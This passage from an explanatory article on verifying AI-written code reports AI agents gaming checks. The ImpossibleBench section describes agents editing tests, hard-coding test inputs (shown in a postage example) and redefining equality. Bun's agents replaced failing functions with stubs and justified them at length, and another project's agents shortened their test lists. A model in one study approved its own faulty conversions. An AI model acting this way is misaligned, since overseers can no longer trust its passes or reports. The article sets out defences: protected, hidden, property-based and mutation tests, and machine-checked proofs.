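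Each model converted each function under three different prompts, for 660 attempts per group. The results changed in 39.7% of attempts on the traps, 12.7% on the removed or renamed features and 7.0% on the controls. For traps involving numbers, the rate was 57%. The prompt that stressed that other programs depended on the function led to the most changes overall, about 32%, compared with 19% for a plain instruction to preserve behaviour.

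The 7.0% probably overstates how often models damage simple code. Two models account for 40 of the 46 control failures, based on counts calculated from the published percentages. Answers were limited to 700 tokens, so some of these failures may be answers that were cut off. Without those two models, the rates are 35.9% for traps and 1.1% for controls, a slightly wider gap. Most of the models are old, and the newest is GPT-5.1, so current models may do better.

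Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the old function and its own conversion, without saying who had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. In 83 of the 262 cases where a trap had changed the result (31.7%), the model wrongly said yes. Three models gave 70 of those 83 wrong answers. Six models recognised all of their own errors, while one approved all 25 of its faulty conversions.

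The model that approved everything often gave the correct rule in its reviews. In one review of a division function, it correctly explained that `/` drops the remainder in Python 2 but not in Python 3, but then cited the shared symbol as evidence that both versions behaved the same. It had compared the functions' text instead of their results. Running both versions on 5 and 2 would have exposed the error.

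Bun's reviewing agents had a better procedure, because they were instructed to find faults rather than answer yes or no. Still, two of them looked at the lines behind the 19 regressions and missed the problem.

### Agents that work around the tests

Running the code helps only if the agent cannot fake the result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents fake it. The benchmark uses tasks from existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail these tests, so every pass is a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench, although its instructions were to follow the specification and stop if the tests were wrong.

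The agents had several methods. Some edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for them, which would look like this in a function that calculates postage:

```python
def postage(weight):
    if weight == 3:       # the only weight in the test
        return 7
    return weight * 2
```

Others redefined what "equal" means, so that every comparison in the tests succeeded.

Newer models still take such shortcuts. When Sumner told the agents to get all of Bun's code to compile, some of them put empty stubs in place of functions that had errors, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both habits stopped within hours. The agents in Huang and colleagues' compiler project shortened their list of test programs. Neither case proves that the agents meant to deceive, but a high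 pass rate is weak evidence that code works if the agent that has to achieve it also controls the tests.

### Protected and hidden tests

The simplest defence is to take the tests out of the author's control. A team can let agents read the tests but have its server restore the approved copy before each run, so agents' edits have no effect. The server should also compare the number of tests that ran with the number from the previous run. There must still be some way to change a test, as Bun's test with 25,000 nested levels shows. An agent that thinks a test is wrong can propose a correction in a separate pull request for a person to approve or reject.

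Tests from outside the project add another kind of independence. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and since version 1.3 the Bun team has added 1,517 of Node's tests to those it runs after every change. Node's developers wrote these tests, so the tests don't repeat the Bun team's misunderstandings.

Hiding the tests prevents special cases like the one in the postage function, which protecting the tests does not, because an agent cannot write an exception for an input it has never seen. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing. But an agent that cannot see the tests can't use them to find its mistakes, and Pan and colleagues traced most of the harm in SWE-Maintain to earlier tests that were already failing unnoticed. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and keep some back for the final decision.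 The team needs to replace the hidden tests from time to time, since every detailed error message reveals something about them.

### Property-based tests

An ordinary test checks one example that somebody thought of. A property-based test states a rule that must hold for all inputs, and the computer generates the examples. For the online shop, the rule is that one order never leads to more than one parcel. Using Python's Hypothesis library, a test could look like this:

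```python
@given(lists(tuples(booleans(), booleans())))
def test_one_parcel(replies):
    # each reply: (order accepted?, success reported?)
    warehouse = FakeWarehouse(replies)
    sync_order("A-100", warehouse, minutes=10)
    assert warehouse.parcels("A-100") <= 1
```

The stand-in warehouse draws two yes-or-no values for each reply. One decides whether it accepts the order and the other whether it reports success, which gives four combinations. In one combination it accepts the order but reports failure, which is the false error from the real warehouse. Whoever writes the test doesn't need to know that this error happens. If all four combinations are equally likely for the first reply, ten runs have about a 6% chance of missing this one (0.75¹⁰). Once the test finds a failure, the library looks for the shortest list of replies that still causes it.

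Someone still has to know the rule and choose useful inputs. One of Bun's regressions was a crash on text that began with a particular two-byte mark and continued with an odd number of bytes. Only about one in 131,000 random byte strings fit (1/65,536 × 1/2), so a test of this function should generate the mark on purpose.

Fuzzing usually checks a weaker property, for example that the program doesn't crash. Since the port, Bun's team has fuzzed all its parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Sumner reports 100 billion runs, which led to about 15 pull requests. This fuzzing would not have found another of the regressions, in which Bun displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

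### Mutation tests

Mutation testing checks how well tests catch changes to the code. A tool makes a small change, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. An agent could make the same change as a surviving mutant without the tests catching it.

Take the correct Python 3 version of the division function, `return a // b`, and four mutants:

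| Mutant | `solve(4, 2) == 2` | `solve(5, 2) == 2` | `solve(9, 2) == 4` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return a * b` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `return a / b` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `return a - b` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `return 2` | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The share of mutants that the tests kill is the mutation score:

Mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants that change behaviour

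With only the first test, the score is 1/4. The second test raises it to 3/4 and the third to 1. The first test misses the error the models made, because `4 / 2` gives 2.0 in Python 3, and Python treats 2.0 and 2 as equal. For this reason, Reddy and colleagues compared types as well as values. With an ordinary comparison, their rate for the traps would have been about 27% instead of 39.7%.

In the online shop, a tool that can delete statements would have removed the fifteen-minute check, run the tests and reported that none failed. The team would have learned that no test would catch the check's removal before an agent actually deleted it. The team might also have concluded that the check was unnecessary, so the report is most useful while somebody still knows why the check is there.

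Mutation testing is slow because each mutant needs another test run. For a suite as large as Bun's, a team would have to mutate only the changed lines and run only the tests that reach them. Some mutants don't change the code's behaviour, and a person or an agent has to pick these out. A high score also doesn't show that the code is right, because tests that check for a wrong result will kill a mutant that corrects it.

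### Proofs that a program rechecks

A proof covers all inputs, while tests examine only some of them. Rust's compiler already provides a limited kind of proof. It accepts ordinary "safe" Rust code only if it can establish that the code never uses memory after releasing it. Like the import checks at OpenAI, the compiler repeats this check after every change, whoever made it. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to ensure part of this safety themselves. Bun still contains a good deal of C and C++ code, which the Rust compiler doesn't check.

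Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, can do the same for almost any property that somebody can state precisely. A small example has three parts:

```lean
def half (n : Nat) : Nat := n / 2

theorem half_ok (n : Nat) :
    2 * half n ≤ n ∧ n < 2 * half n + 2 := by
  unfold half
  omega
```

The first line is the code, which divides a whole number by two and drops the remainder. The theorem is the specification, which states that for every n, twice the result is at most n and falls short of it by less than 2. The last two lines are the proof, in which Lean inserts the definition of `half` and then uses `omega`, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

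`omega` constructs a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed logical rules. Only the kernel has to be right, because a faulty procedure or a careless agent may fail to find a proof but cannot get an invalid one accepted. If a later agent changes the code to `(n + 1) / 2`, the theorem becomes false (for n = 1, the result is 1, and twice that is more than 1). The proof then fails and the project no longer builds.

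Agents can cheat on proofs too, though in fewer ways than on tests. They could weaken the theorem, add a convenient assumption or use Lean's keyword `sorry`, which leaves a gap in a proof. A team can protect the text of the theorems as it protects tests, and Lean can list the assumptions behind each proof, so nobody needs to read the proof itself.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude, a general model without special training for proofs, then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data gives back the original, at every compression level. A later agent can speed up the compression code or reorganise it completely, and as long as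 the proof still passes Lean's checker, decompression will return the original data.

One objection is that proofs take a lot of work to keep up to date. Even a harmless change to the code can break a proof, because the proof follows the code's structure. The proof in *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) took about 200,000 lines for an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines per line of code. Agents weaken this objection because they can write the repairs, and the proof checker rejects any that are wrong. The zlib project shows that an agent can produce such proofs, but not how much work it takes to maintain them through years of changes.

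A proof also doesn't cover the software around the proved code. In 2026, Kiran Gopinathan fuzzed the Lean version of zlib and found two faults. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The other was in a part of the library that reads archive files, which had no proof. He found no faults in the proved code, so the proof had at least narrowed down where faults could be, but the surrounding code still needs tests.

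The most serious problem is a specification that is wrong or incomplete. A "compression" function that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem about getting the original data back, because the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller or readable by other programs. The existing zlib tests cover some of these requirements. A team can also write a slow but simple version of a program, test it thoroughly, and use it as the specification for a fast one. People then have to review the simple version carefully, but not every later rewrite of the fast one.

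For the online shop, the specification would have to describe the warehouse as well as the program. If it assumed that an error always means a rejected order, an agent could delete the fifteen-minute check and still prove that each order leads to at most one parcel. If it allowed for a warehouse that accepts an order but still reports an error, the proof would fail without the check.
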